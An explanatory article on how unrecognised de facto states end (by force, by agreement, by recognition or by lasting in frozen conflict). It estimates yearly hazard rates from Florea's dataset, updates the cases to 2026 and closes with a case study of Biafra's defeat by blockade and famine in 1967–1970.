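# How de facto states end: forcible reintegration, frozen conflict or recognition

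## What a de facto state is and the ways it can end

A de facto state is a separatist entity that controls and governs territory but lacks general international recognition. It has a government, armed forces and a settled population, yet most other states regard its land as part of another country. Somaliland, in the north of Somalia, is a clear example. It declared independence in 1991 after the Somali central government collapsed, and has since adopted a constitution by referendum, held multiparty elections and set up its own currency, army and police. No member of the United Nations (UN) accepted it as a state until Israel did so in December 2025. Israel was still the only UN member to have done so two months later, according to Tekuya's *Two Distinct Legal Regimes of State Recognition* (2026). The United States reaffirmed Somalia's sovereignty over the territory in November 2026, according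 to Garowe Online's *U.S. Reaffirms Recognition of Somalia’s Sovereignty, Including Somaliland* (2026).

Writers also call de facto states "quasi-states", "unrecognised states" or "contested states". In *Państwa de facto*, Sosnowski (2025) compared the terms and preferred "de facto state", partly because it is widely used and neutral.

### Seven criteria

The political scientist Scott Pegg gave the term its first careful definition in the late 1990s. As Sosnowski summarises it, a de facto state has an organised leadership that rose with local support, provides services to a population on territory it has held for an extended period, and seeks recognition without getting it. That describes the phenomenon well enough, but anyone who wants to count cases needs sharper edges. How long is an extended period? Florea (2014), in *De Facto States in International Politics (1945–2011)*, introduced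 a dataset with a stricter definition, and a 2017 article by the same author on the survival of these entities applied seven criteria. A de facto state:

- belongs to a recognised country, or is under its administration, and is not a colonial possession
- seeks some degree of separation from that country, and has declared independence or shown that it wants it, for example through a referendum
- has military control over territory, or parts of a territory, with a permanent population
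- operates without the approval of the country's government
- carries out at least the basic functions of government, such as keeping order
- lacks international legal sovereignty, the standing that recognised states grant one another
- has existed for at least 24 months.

Several kinds of armed group look similar but fail one of these tests. A warlord may hold a valley and tax everyone in it for twenty years, but the valley is not a de facto state if the warlord is not trying to secede. Rebels who want to take over the whole country do not qualify either. UNITA, the Angolan rebel movement, ran large parts of Angola for years but aimed to govern all of it. Autonomous regions that exist by agreement with the central government also fall outside the definition.

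The 24-month minimum affects counts of outcomes more than any other criterion. Tuareg rebels proclaimed the state of Azawad in northern Mali in 2012 but lost its main towns to Islamist fighters within months, so Azawad does not qualify. Other datasets have much looser criteria. *Membership Has Its Privileges* (Fazal and Griffiths, 2014) lists 403 secessionist movements between 1816 and 2011. To be included, a movement had to last at least a week, involve at least 100 people, have a flag, declare independence and claim at least 100 square kilometres, but it did not have to govern anyone. Because of the 24-month minimum, survival figures for de facto states leave out every attempt that failed in its first two years, which are probably among the most dangerous.

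### Parent state, patron and recognition

The parent state is the recognised state to which the territory legally belongs, such as Somalia for Somaliland, Georgia for Abkhazia or Moldova for Transnistria. Many de facto states also have a patron, an outside state that arms, funds or protects them. Sosnowski counts a state as a patron only if it offers some kind of security guarantee that deters the parent state from attacking. Turkey does this for Northern Cyprus, where it also supplies most of the military defence, according to Kolstø (2006), in *The Sustainability and Future of Unrecognized Quasi-States*. A government can deal with a de facto state without being its patron. Ethiopia and Kenya keep missions in Somaliland and accept its passports, as Tekuya notes, but neither has undertaken to defend it.

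Recognition is acceptance by other states that an entity is a state. Each government decides for itself, so some entities are recognised by more states than others. Only Turkey recognises Northern Cyprus, while much of the world recognises Kosovo, though it still has no UN seat. General recognition means acceptance by most states, usually with UN membership.

Lawyers disagree about what recognition does. On the older, "constitutive" view, it creates the state. On the "declaratory" view, which Tekuya describes as the more widely held today, a state exists once it meets objective conditions, and recognition only acknowledges that fact. The usual conditions come from the Montevideo Convention of 1933: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Tekuya argues that Somaliland meets all four. Even if it does, it has not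 gained the usual benefits of statehood, because lenders, insurers and international organisations base their decisions on recognition.

### What non-recognition costs

Fazal and Griffiths interviewed representatives of new states, secessionist groups and international organisations about the benefits of membership, many of which are financial. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to its members, and the 14 new states that drew on it after the Cold War received loans averaging more than $113 million. The newest UN members typically got between $1 million and $6 million from UN agencies in the year after they joined. A de facto state gets no IMF loans. It also struggles to attract private money, because the public agencies that insure foreign investors against political risk work only with recognised states. Somaliland's representative in Washington told Fazal and Griffiths that traders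 had difficulty insuring freight, and that without an internationally recognised central bank the government had to rely on foreign accounts. Nagorno-Karabakh, the Armenian-run territory inside Azerbaijan, had no postal identity, so nobody abroad could send it a parcel directly.

Kolstø adds that foreign firms doubt whether a contract with a de facto state will be upheld abroad, and that they fear losing access to the parent state's market, which is normally larger. The parent state can sometimes organise an embargo, as Cyprus did against the north. Greek Cypriots had incomes three to four times those of Turkish Cypriots when Kolstø wrote, although the embargo is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Smuggling tends to replace the lost legal trade, and the profits go more to officials and their partners than to the treasury.

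The loss of legal protection is more dangerous than any of this. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to use or threaten force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. The rule has not stopped wars, but the conquest of a recognised state has become very rare. Fazal and Griffiths list two violent state deaths since 1945, South Vietnam and Kuwait, and Kuwait regained its independence within months. No such rule protects a de facto state from its parent state. When the parent state attacks, most governments see a country restoring control over its own land. Weapons are also hard to buy openly, because any government that sells them is arming rebels against a fellow UN member. De facto states therefore spend a disproportionate share of their small budgets on defence, and most rely on a patron.

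### Why the rules favour existing borders

Secession does not in itself break international law. In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo, the International Court of Justice found no general prohibition on declarations of independence. Existing states decide whether to recognize the new entity, and they have reasons to refuse. Many have restive regions of their own, and Kolstø points out that recognizing one separatist entity, even as a declared exception, encourages the leaders of others. The UN Charter proclaims the self-determination of peoples, but governments have mostly read "people" as the whole population of a state, which gives a region no right to leave.

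When new states appear, the principle of *uti possidetis* ("as you possess") keeps them within earlier administrative boundaries. Fazal and Griffiths show that its use has shifted over time. In the early 1800s it helped the successors of the Spanish Empire avoid border disputes with one another. During decolonisation it disqualified separatist claims inside the former colonies. When the Soviet Union broke up, the fifteen union republics became states, but units one level below them, such as Chechnya, did not.

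African governments have gone furthest, pledging in the Cairo Declaration of 1964 to respect the borders that existed at independence. The founding treaty of the African Union repeats the commitment. Tekuya concludes that African states have a duty not to recognise a breakaway region unless its parent state consents, as Ethiopia did for Eritrea in 1993 and Sudan for South Sudan in 2011. Tekuya inferred this duty from those texts, and four African governments recognised Biafra in 1968 despite the Cairo pledge. The African Union itself, however, has been consistent. Eleven days after Israel recognised Somaliland, an African Union council demanded that Israel reverse the decision, as reported in The Algemeiner's *African Union Calls for Immediate Revocation of Somaliland’s Recognition by Israel* (2026).

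Outside Africa, too, the parent state's consent is the clearest route to recognition. Some governments consent under pressure, and Fazal and Griffiths count Sudan among them.

### Four ways to end, and one way to last

In forcible reintegration, the parent state regains the territory by military means. Nigeria did this to Biafra in 1970 and Croatia to most of Serb Krajina in 1995.

In negotiated reintegration, the territory returns under an agreement, usually with some autonomy. Bougainville reached such an agreement with Papua New Guinea in 2001, and the promise of a later referendum on independence helped persuade its leaders. Kolstø judged in 2006 that such a federal arrangement was the most likely end for most de facto states because it would leave the fewest people angry enough to overturn it. His own examples gave this limited support. The Bosnian Serb entity, Republika Srpska, entered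 a common Bosnian state in 1995 only after a bombing campaign, and its patron, Serbia, bypassed its leaders in the negotiations. In Cyprus, Greek Cypriot voters rejected a UN reunification plan in 2004, knowing that their side would join the European Union either way.

Absorption by the patron means the patron annexes the de facto state or takes over its government. In 2006 Kolstø could find no clear case, only Nagorno-Karabakh's unacknowledged merger with Armenia. A clear case came in 2022, when Russia annexed the Donetsk and Luhansk "people's republics" in eastern Ukraine. Most separatist leaders say they want general recognition, which Eritrea and South Sudan achieved.

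Many de facto states have met none of these ends and survive in a frozen conflict, in which large-scale fighting has stopped but the issue that caused it is unresolved and war could resume. *The Frozen Conflict Dataset* (Klosek, Bahenský and colleagues) lists 17 such conflicts between a state and a de facto state from 1946 to 2011. Eleven were still ongoing at the end of that period. Of the six that had ended, two returned to open war, in Chechnya and in the Tamil-held part of Sri Lanka. A long period without major fighting is therefore weak evidence that a territory is safe.

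### The commitment problem

War is destructive and non-recognition is expensive, yet the two sides often fail to compromise, partly because separatist leaders would have to give up high office and sometimes a profitable smuggling trade. A deal can also fail even when both sides would gain from it, because one of them cannot trust the other to keep it later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

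In an invented example, a rebel army holds a province that yields 100 million dollars a year. While the stand-off lasts, soldiers and lost trade cost 20 million, and each side ends up with 40. The government, weakened by an economic crisis, offers autonomy and an even split of the revenue if the rebels disarm. Each side would then get 50, so both would gain if the deal held. But if the government recovers after a year, it can cut the rebels' share to 10, because they no longer have an army. Over ten years the rebels would receive 500 million if the government kept its word, 140 million if it broke it after the first year, and 400 million if they had stayed armed. They should therefore sign only if they think the government is at least about 72% likely to keep its word. Even a government that is sincere when it makes the offer cannot bind itself, or its successors, to turn down an extra 40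 million a year once nobody can resist.

Fearon (2004) built this reasoning into a formal model of secessionist war. In each peaceful period, chance makes the government strong or weak, and the government decides how much control over the region to keep. The rebels can start a war only when the government is weak. A weak government would like to promise lasting autonomy, but everyone knows that its weakness will pass. In the model, the two sides may then fight for years with little hope of winning, even though both would prefer certain bargains to war. A rival explanation is that wars drag on because each side hides its true strength and resolve. Fearon finds this plausible early in a war but much less so after many years, when the fighters know each other well.

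The record of civil wars fits the argument. Walter (1997) examined 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990 in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*. Formal peace talks took place in 17, and nearly all produced at least a draft ceasefire, so the parties could often find terms. Yet only 20% of civil wars ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55% of wars between states, where both sides keep their armies after a treaty. Negotiations always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms and usually failed otherwise. The sample is small, and outsiders may prefer to guarantee deals that already look promising, so these results probably overstate the effect of a guarantee.

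Walter also argues that a credible guarantor needs its own interest in the outcome, enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and some visible sign of resolve, such as troops on the ground. Few outside powers meet all three conditions in a remote separatist dispute. Peacekeepers who arrive before a settlement can also make reaching one less urgent. Kolstø observes that in practice they serve as extra border guards for the de facto state, since the parent state is more likely to restart the war.

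## How many have ended, how, and how fast

Florea's dataset lists 34 de facto states that existed at some time between 1945 and 2011. By the end of 2011, parent states had retaken six by force, six had rejoined by agreement and four had become states. The remaining 18 still existed, and no patron had yet annexed any of the 34.

| Outcome by the end of 2011 | Number | Share of the 34 | Cases include |
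|---|---|---|---|
| Forcible reintegration | 6 | 18% | Katanga (Congo), Biafra (Nigeria), Serb Krajina (Croatia), Chechnya (Russia), Tamil Eelam (Sri Lanka) |
| Negotiated reintegration | 6 | 18% | Rwenzururu (Uganda), Gagauzia (Moldova), Bougainville (Papua New Guinea), Aceh (Indonesia) |
| Statehood | 4 | 12% | Eritrea, East Timor, Kosovo, South Sudan |
| Still alive | 18 | 53% | Taiwan, Northern Cyprus, Transnistria, Somaliland |

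Florea puts the median survival time of de facto states at 345 months, or nearly 29 years, but individual cases vary widely. Katanga lasted 30 months and Biafra 31, while the Karen, an ethnic minority in Myanmar, have held territory near the Thai border since about 1950.

### From counts to a yearly rate

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a defined set of past cases. For forcible reintegration, it is 6 in 34 (18%) among all the entities and 6 in 16 (38%) among those that had ended. Neither figure accounts for timing, because an entity that fell after three years counts the same as one that fell after 25.

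It is hard to measure how long de facto states last because 18 of them still existed when the data stopped in 2011. Their full lifespans are unknown, which makes them censored cases. Leaving them out would make de facto states look far more fragile than they are, and treating 2011 as the year they ended would understate their lifespans. The usual solution is to count the years in which each entity could have ended, whether or not it did. An entity that existed from 1991 to 2011 contributes 20 years and no ending.

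Added up this way, the 34 entities existed for about 780 state-years. Dividing endings by state-years gives an average hazard rate, the chance that an entity ends in a given year if it has survived until then:

- all endings: 16 / 780 = 2.1% a year
- forcible reintegration: 6 / 780 = 0.8% a year
- negotiated reintegration: 6 / 780 = 0.8% a year
- statehood: 4 / 780 = 0.5% a year

If the rate is constant, a de facto state's chance of surviving ten years is (1 − 0.0205)^10, or about 81%. The other 19% is roughly a 7% chance of ending by force, 7% by agreement and 5% by statehood. The chance of surviving 25 years is about 60%.

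With only sixteen endings, a conventional 95% interval around the count runs from about 9 to 26, so the underlying rate could plausibly be between 1.2% and 3.3% a year, and ten-year survival between 71% and 89%. The rate may also vary over time. At a constant 2.1% a year, half of all de facto states would be gone after about 400 months, but Florea's median is 345. Endings may therefore have come somewhat faster in a state's first three decades and more slowly afterwards, though with so few long-lived cases the difference could be chance.

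### A second count

The Frozen Conflict Dataset provides a partial check. Of its 17 conflicts with a de facto state, six had ended by 2011: two in renewed war, two peacefully, and two by "withering". The PRCP, a peace research centre in Prague, compiled the dataset from two existing catalogues of wars, leaving out conflicts whose initial war had killed fewer than 500 people in battle. Two coders then judged how each remaining dispute had ended.

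The two peaceful endings, in East Timor and South Sudan, both produced new states. The two classed as having withered were Aceh and Iraqi Kurdistan. Aceh's rebels had signed a peace agreement in 2005, so this category can include a negotiated return to the parent state.

The start and end years that Klosek and colleagues list for these 17 conflicts add up to about 360 years. Six endings in that time is 1.7% a year, close to the rate from Florea's data. Most of the same territories appear in both datasets, so the two rates are not independent estimates. The datasets also differ because Klosek and colleagues time the conflict, which can end while the de facto state survives, and they class the disputes over Taiwan and Northern Cyprus as conflicts between ordinary states.

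### The 18 survivors in December 2026

Fifteen years have passed since Florea's data stop. At the old rate, about five of the 18 survivors should have ended by now.

Only Nagorno-Karabakh, which Azerbaijan took by force in 2023, has clearly done so. Mindanao, in the southern Philippines, is probably a second case. The main Muslim rebel movement there gave up its demand for independence in a 2014 peace agreement, and an autonomous regional government took office in 2019. By the definitions used here, that is negotiated reintegration.

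The survivors with powerful backers have changed less. De Facto States Research Unit's *Overview of 2025*, from a group at the University of Tartu in Estonia, describes their position at the end of that year:

- **Taiwan** had formal recognition from 11 UN members and the Holy See. The United States kept selling it arms without formally promising to defend it.
- **Northern Cyprus** elected a president, Tufan Erhürman, who wants a federation with the Greek Cypriots. That would end the de facto state by agreement, but the two sides have held no formal peace talks since 2017.
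- **Abkhazia** still depended on Russian money and troops. In 2024, protests against a plan to let Russians buy property there brought down its president.
- **South Ossetia** was bringing its laws, armed forces and customs into line with Russia's, so a strict coder might soon call it absorbed.
- **Transnistria** remained unrecognised by any UN member.

In May 2026 Russia made it easier for Transnistria's residents to get Russian passports, according to Holistic News' *Between Statehood and Strategy*. Russia had earlier handed out passports in other separatist territories.

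Somaliland gained Israel's recognition in December 2025 but has lost territory. The two governments exchanged ambassadors the following year, according to allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026). After elections weakened Israel's prime minister in 2026, Israeli officials assured Somaliland's leaders that the recognition would stand, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel promises Somaliland recognition will remain unchanged under new gov't*. Somaliland still counts as a de facto state, just as Northern Cyprus does with one recognition since 1983. In the east, clan forces that prefer union with Somalia drove out Somaliland's army in 2023. A map of Somalia in April 2026 by PolGeoNow (2026), a site that tracks territorial control, shows their area as the North East State, allied with the Somali government. A count of endings leaves out losses like this because Somaliland still exists.

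Neighbouring Puntland has never sought full independence, but in 2024 it stopped recognising the authority of Somalia's federal government in a dispute over the constitution and has governed itself since.

The Karen and Kachin territories in Myanmar are among the survivors, and control there shifts with the civil war. In July 2025 a Myanmar research institute estimated that the Karen National Union, the main Karen organisation, held about 800 kilometres of the Thai border, or a third of it. The organisation put its share at 90%, according to Karen News' *KNU Disputes Report Saying it Controls a Third of Thai Border Areas* (2025). By November 2026 the army was counterattacking and had retaken two outposts (DVB, *KNU confirms loss of two regime outposts to military in Karen State*, 2026). The Kachin forces were still gaining ground in late 2024, when they seized a rare-earth mining area on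 the Chinese border.

Most of the world's states recognise Palestine, but it has weak control of its territory. The De Facto States Research Unit counts 156 governments that had recognised it by late 2025, though it is still not a full UN member. Israeli buffer zones reportedly covered 75% of Gaza in mid-2025, and Israel approved a record number of new settlement outposts in the West Bank.

The government of Western Sahara is also recognized by some states but controls little of the land it claims. It runs refugee camps in Algeria and a strip of desert beyond the wall Morocco built, while Morocco holds the rest of the territory. In October 2025 the UN Security Council described Morocco's offer of autonomy as a serious basis for negotiations, but also reaffirmed the Sahrawis' right to self-determination.

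The separatist movements in Cabinda, an oil-producing part of Angola, and Casamance, in southern Senegal, are weaker still. Both have fought for decades without holding any major town, and Senegal's army overran several of the Casamance rebels' bases in 2021 and 2022. Probably neither movement still governs many people.

Iraqi Kurdistan and Republika Srpska are secure, but they may not belong on the list. Iraq's 2005 constitution makes the Kurdish region part of a federation, and the 1995 peace agreement made Republika Srpska one of Bosnia's two halves. The Kurds did hold an independence referendum in 2017, and Baghdad responded by retaking the disputed city of Kirkuk but left the region's autonomy in place.

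That makes one or two endings, compared with about five expected at the old rate. If each of the 18 faced an independent 2.1% risk every year, the chance of two or fewer endings in 15 years would be about 10%, and the chance of at most one would be about 3%. Luck could therefore explain much of the gap, especially since the old rate is uncertain.

Selection probably also explains some of it. The weakest de facto states had already fallen by 2011, so the 18 that remained were stronger than average. The rest may come from counting borderline cases as de facto states. A definition that required real control over a population could exclude Cabinda and Casamance, and perhaps Western Sahara, which would bring the total to four or five.

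### Entities that arose after 2011

Several new de facto states have appeared since Florea's data end, and they have fared much worse than the old ones. The clearest examples are the Donetsk and Luhansk "people's republics", which Russian-backed separatists proclaimed in 2014. Florea's *Rebel governance in de facto states* treats Luhansk as a de facto state with only rudimentary institutions. Russia annexed both in 2022, after a little more than eight years. The earlier table does not include annexation as an outcome.

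The Kurdish-led administration in north-east Syria arose in 2012 and has been returning to Syrian control by agreement. In southern Yemen, the Southern Transitional Council, which wants to restore the separate state that existed there until 1990, seized the port of Aden in 2019. A PolGeoNow map (2026) still showed it holding territory that autumn. The Arakan Army, which overran most of Rakhine State in western Myanmar in 2023 and 2024, is a more doubtful case because its leaders have spoken of confederation as well as independence.

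This count excludes the Islamic State, even though it governed millions of people in Iraq and Syria, because it wanted to replace the existing states rather than secede from one. It also excludes Yemen's Houthis because they claim to be the government of the whole country.

Excluding the Arakan Army, the newcomers existed for a combined total of just under 40 years, and three of them ended, if north-east Syria counts. That is about 8% a year, compared with less than 1% for the 18 older survivors over the same period. Four cases, all formed in or next to major wars, cannot establish a rate, but the contrast fits the idea that de facto states are most likely to end when they are young.

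After 2011, the old survivors and the newcomers together ended at a rate of about 1.7% a year. Adding those years to the ones Florea covers gives 21 endings in roughly 1,080 state-years, or 1.9% a year. The long-run average has barely changed, but it is probably too high for a de facto state that has already lasted 30 years and too low for one in its first decade.

### How definitions move the figures

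Some of Florea's coding decisions are open to dispute. Florea codes Kosovo as a state from 2008, although it has no UN seat and, according to the De Facto States Research Unit, five European Union members still refuse to recognise it. Mylonas (2019), in *The Geopolitics of De Facto States*, built a list mostly from Florea's data but counted Kosovo as a surviving de facto state, so only three entities on the list became recognised states.

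Florea's data include Taiwan from 1971, when its government lost China's seat at the UN, although that government had ruled the island separately from the mainland since 1949. The data include South Sudan from 1956, the year Sudan became independent, although southern rebels governed very little then. They also count the 11 years of peace between 1972 and 1983, when the south had autonomy by agreement. One could just as well count two southern entities, one that rejoined Sudan by agreement in 1972 and another that began in 1983 and won independence.

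Each row below changes one decision and leaves everything else alone.

| Coding decision | Endings | State-years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florea's data unchanged | 16 | 780 | 2.1% |
| Kosovo still a de facto state in 2011 | 15 | 784 | 1.9% |
| Taiwan dated from 1949 | 16 | 802 | 2.0% |
| South Sudan dated from 1983 | 16 | 753 | 2.1% |
| South Sudan split into two entities | 17 | 769 | 2.2% |
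| Iraqi Kurdistan ended in 2003, as in the Frozen Conflict Dataset | 17 | 772 | 2.2% |

The overall rate hardly changes, but the rates for particular outcomes are much less stable because each is based on only four to six cases. Removing Kosovo from the list of new states, for example, cuts the rate of statehood by a quarter.

The choice of end date can change whether a de facto state counts as ended by force or by agreement. One example is Anjouan, an island that broke away from the Comoros in 1997. Florea dates its end to 2008, when Comorian and African Union troops invaded. Kursani (2020), in *Contested states*, dates it to 2000, when the island's leaders signed an agreement to give up independence. On Kursani's reading, there were five endings by force and seven by agreement.

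Kursani also includes Bangladesh, from its victory over Pakistan in December 1971 until it joined the UN in 1974. Adding it to Florea's list would raise the number of new states from four to five.

A wider definition makes a much bigger difference. *Territorial Contenders* (Lemke and Crabtree 2019) describes a dataset of 187 groups in 62 countries that took territory from a government, including warlords and rebels who wanted to rule the whole country. It contains 1,942 yearly observations, an average of about 10 years per group, compared with about 23 years for Florea's de facto states. Both averages understate how long the groups lasted, because some still existed when the data ended. Separatists may hold out longer because they defend a fixed homeland with a loyal population, or the gap may arise because Florea's criteria exclude more of the weak groups.

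Lemke has since extended the data back to 1810. In a note on the resulting book, Gleditsch reports that death rates for these groups appear lower after 1945. Including nineteenth-century cases would therefore probably make today's de facto states look more fragile than they are.

The 24-month minimum biases the rate downwards because it excludes entities that ended early, such as the Kurdish Republic of Mahabad, which Iran crushed in 1946 after less than a year. If the 780 state-years include the first two years of each entity on the list, 68 of them are years in which no entity could have ended and still made the list. Without those years, the rate is 16 in 712, or 2.2%.

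The exact cut-off also matters. Katanga and Biafra exceeded the minimum by only six or seven months. A three-year minimum would remove both, which make up a third of all the endings by force.

That correction still leaves out the early failures, and nobody has a reliable count of them. Suppose, for illustration, that ten more entities met all of Florea's other criteria but collapsed within two years. Then 34 of 44, or 77%, would have reached the minimum age. With 81% of those surviving the next ten years, a new de facto state would have about a 63% chance of lasting twelve years. Applying the 2.1% rate from the first day would instead give 78%.

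## Biafra's defeat by blockade, 1967–1970

Biafra, the former Eastern Region of Nigeria, covered about 75,000 square kilometres and had 13 million people. It had oil, trained officers and, eventually, recognition from five governments. It declared independence on 30 May 1967 and surrendered in January 1970. Nigeria took the coast first, which cut Biafra off from most of its revenue, open trade and much of its food, and then slowly wore down the landlocked remainder.

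### From the massacres to secession

Nigeria became independent from Britain in 1960 as a federation of three main regions. The Igbo were the largest group in the east, the Yoruba in the west and the Hausa-Fulani in the north. In January 1966 a group of junior officers, most of them Igbo, killed the prime minister and several other leading politicians. An Igbo general, Johnson Aguiyi-Ironsi, then took charge and in May decreed that a unitary state would replace the regions. Many northerners saw this as an Igbo takeover. Mobs in northern towns killed Igbo residents, and northern officers killed Ironsi in July. Worse massacres of Igbo followed in September.

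Estimates of the dead range from 3,000 to 30,000, according to a case study at Tufts University. The Eastern government first reported 7,000 and later raised its figure to 30,000. Somewhere between 150,000 and more than a million survivors fled east, and many Easterners concluded that the federal government could not or would not protect them.

The new head of state, Yakubu Gowon, met the regional military governors at Aburi in Ghana in January 1967. They renounced force and agreed that the regions needed more autonomy. A federal decree in March gave every governor a veto over some national decisions, but it also let the federal government declare an emergency in a region without its governor's consent and take over a region to prevent secession. Chukwuemeka Odumegwu Ojukwu, the Eastern governor, rejected the decree. This was a commitment problem because the East would keep its autonomy only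 as long as the federal government chose not to use those powers.

The two sides also argued over money. The East complained that it supplied about 35% of federal revenue and got back about 14%, and from April it kept the taxes it collected. On 27 May Gowon announced that twelve states would replace the regions. The plan split the East into three and gave its non-Igbo minorities, about a third of the population, states of their own. Ojukwu declared independence three days later.

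### The loss of the coast

Nigeria imposed a naval blockade as soon as the East seceded but at first let oil tankers through. In June Ojukwu ordered the oil companies to pay their royalties to Biafra. The largest, Shell-BP, owed an estimated $15–19 million and reportedly offered a token payment. On 4 July Nigeria extended the blockade to oil, and Shell-BP suspended operations. Biafra lost its main source of income two days before the ground war began. The closure also cost Nigeria an estimated $840,000 a week, but most of its revenue came from the other regions.

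Each side began the war with only 7,000 to 8,000 troops, according to *Biafra* (Colwall, 1968), a chronology written for the US Congress. In August a Biafran force crossed the Niger River into the Mid-West, where mutinous soldiers joined it. The force took Benin City and pushed on to Ore, about 217 kilometres from Lagos, then the federal capital. Biafra never again came so close to threatening the federal government. Federal troops retook Benin City in September and captured Enugu, the Biafran capital, on 4 October.

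Other federal units were meanwhile cutting Biafra off from the sea. In July 1967 they took Bonny, the port that handled two-thirds of Nigeria's crude oil exports. They took Calabar in October and Port Harcourt, Biafra's last seaport, in May 1968.

Nigeria also targeted Biafra's cash reserves. Biafra had seized Nigerian banknotes worth about $104 million at secession and was using them to buy arms abroad. In January 1968 the federal government withdrew the old notes from circulation. Biafran agents got rid of about $48 million before the deadline, and the rest became worthless. Biafra then printed its own currency, which had no value outside its territory.

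By August 1968 Biafra had lost more than two-thirds of its territory. The first two rows below come from Colwall and the third from *U.S. Options in Biafra Relief* (Kissinger, 1969), a memo to President Nixon from his national security adviser.

| Date | Territory held (sq km) | People in it |
|---|---|---|
| July 1967 | 75,000 | 13 million |
| August 1968 | 23,000 | 8 million |
| January 1969 | 8,000 | 4–6 million |

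By early 1969 the enclave measured roughly 110 by 65 kilometres and depended on one working airstrip, at Uli, which aircraft used only at night. The enclave was as exposed to blockade as Nagorno-Karabakh would be when Azerbaijan closed the only road linking that territory to Armenia.

Even so, the federal army needed another year to finish the war. It had grown to between 40,000 and 50,000 men by early 1968, when Biafra claimed 60,000. A federal "final offensive" that August took Aba and Owerri but then stalled, and Biafran troops recaptured Owerri in early 1969. In his memo, Kissinger put the federal advantage in troops at two to one but judged that French arms and higher morale had made Biafra an equal match for the moment. By the end of the war, Nigeria had an estimated 200,000 or more soldiers and Biafra an estimated 50,000 to 100,000. In January 1970 a federal force of about 120,000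 took Owerri and Uli within a week. Ojukwu flew to Ivory Coast, and his deputy, Philip Effiong, surrendered.

### The famine

The Eastern Region had imported its beef from the north and caught fish along the coast and rivers. Secession stopped the beef imports, and the federal advance cut off the supply of fish. In April 1968 federal troops took Abakaliki, one of the main farming areas, while refugees crowded into the land that remained. People ran short of protein first, and by that autumn yams and cassava were running out too.

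Nobody counted the dead reliably. In July 1968 a British minister, using federal data, spoke of 200 to 300 starvation deaths a day. In September the Red Cross estimated 8,000 to 10,000 a day, based on samples of villages, camps and hospitals inside Biafra. At 8,000 a day, a million people would have died in about four months. The Red Cross reported a clear improvement in October, so the worst period was probably short.

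The Tufts case study found estimates of civilian deaths over the whole war ranging from 500,000 to 6 million, with about one million a common figure. *The Nigeria–Biafra war* (Heerten and Moses, 2014) gives one to three million. Six million is very unlikely, because it would be nearly half the region's pre-war population. Biafran officials had reason to exaggerate the toll, while British and American officials who favoured a united Nigeria had reason to understate it. The toll is still disputed, and in 2025 Gowon said the Igbo dead were "not in millions" (Peoples Gazette, 2025). Estimates of soldiers killed range from 45,000 to 100,000, far below any of these totals, so hunger and disease caused most of the deaths.

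### Five recognitions and a secret arms supply

Tanzania recognised Biafra on 13 April 1968, Gabon on 8 May, Ivory Coast on 14 May and Zambia on 20 May. Haiti followed in March 1969. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, argued that African unity was worth defending only if people chose it freely, and that the people of Eastern Nigeria no longer did.

Recognition came too late and from states that were too weak. Port Harcourt fell the day before Zambia's announcement, and none of the five states that recognised Biafra could reopen a port, finance a war or change how other countries treated Nigeria. Heerten and Moses argue that Nigeria's great strategic advantage was its standing as a recognised state, more than its army. Nigeria's forces were small, but the blockade held because foreign governments and companies went along with it. Nigeria could also buy weapons openly, while Biafra had to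 use the black market.

Britain, Nigeria's traditional supplier, sold it arms but initially refused to provide aircraft. The Soviet Union supplied them instead, and by late August 1967 Nigeria had begun to receive a consignment that included 16 MiG-17 fighters. The United States sold arms to neither side.

Biafra first bought weapons through Portugal, then turned increasingly to France. President de Gaulle preferred a divided Nigeria to a large English-speaking power among France's former colonies, but he would not recognise Biafra and wanted any help kept secret. President Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Ivory Coast pressed him to do more because he feared Soviet influence in Nigeria. The first French shipments were German and Italian weapons from the Second World War with the serial numbers removed. Larger deliveries came through Ivory Coast and Gabon from the autumn of 1968, and South Africa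 joined the effort in 1969. Ivory Coast and Gabon had both recognised Biafra, but they helped it survive with airfields and arms rather than through the legal effect of recognition.

The Organisation of African Unity (OAU), the forerunner of the African Union, backed Nigeria, in line with the Cairo pledge on borders. In his memo, Kissinger counted 2,000 ethnic groups in 41 African states and described secession as "a recurrent nightmare for most leaders". In November 1967 an OAU mission urged Biafra to renounce independence and accept the twelve states, and the organisation repeated the demand in September 1968. Because the OAU had already ruled out Biafra's main aim, Biafra could hardly accept it as a neutral mediator.

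Peace talks in Uganda in May 1968 broke down because Biafra wanted a ceasefire before it discussed its status, while Nigeria wanted Biafra to give up independence before any ceasefire. A ceasefire would have let Biafra rearm, and renouncing independence would have left the Igbo relying on promises from a government they blamed for failing to stop the massacres.

Katanga, the copper-rich province that broke away from Congo in 1960, also fell after about two and a half years, though it kept its income for much longer. A Belgian-controlled mining company kept paying it taxes, and Belgian officers helped build its army. But no state recognised it, and UN troops ended the secession in January 1963. Congo's government could not have retaken the province so quickly alone. In both Biafra and Katanga, natural wealth gave a foreign government or company a reason to help the separatists and gave the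 parent state a strong reason to fight. Kolstø contrasts resource-rich Biafra with Somaliland, which is poor and has lasted far longer.

### Did outside help prolong the war?

Food reached the enclave mainly on night flights run by the Red Cross and Joint Church Aid, a group of church charities. Pérouse de Montclos (2009) argues in *Humanitarian Aid and the Biafra War* that Biafra had lost militarily when Port Harcourt fell, and that relief let it fight on for more than a year. Some early flights carried both food and weapons, and church agencies helped enlarge the Uli airstrip, which arms flights also used. Relief supplies fed soldiers as well as civilians.

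The charities also gave the Biafran government foreign currency it could spend on arms, because they had to buy local currency to work in the enclave. Pérouse de Montclos cites a 1969 estimate that relief and mission groups had supplied £4.3 million in foreign exchange, compared with £2 million from the French secret service and just under £1 million from other donors. On those figures, charities provided about 60% of Biafra's hard currency.

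He also cites an estimate that 15% of $250 million in aid, or $37.5 million, was spent directly on military items. That is about twice the value of all the foreign exchange in the 1969 estimate. The two figures may cover different periods, but the gap shows how uncertain the accounting is.

Defenders of the airlift reply that Biafra did not need it to get arms. The writer Dan Jacobs pointed out that planes carrying weapons kept landing at Uli while relief flights were suspended. In June 1969 Nigerian forces shot down a Red Cross aircraft, and the Red Cross airlift soon ended. It had been feeding one to two million people, according to *Next Steps in Nigeria-Biafra* (Kissinger, 1969). Biafra held out for another seven months, but church flights continued, so this was only a partial test of how it would have fared without relief.

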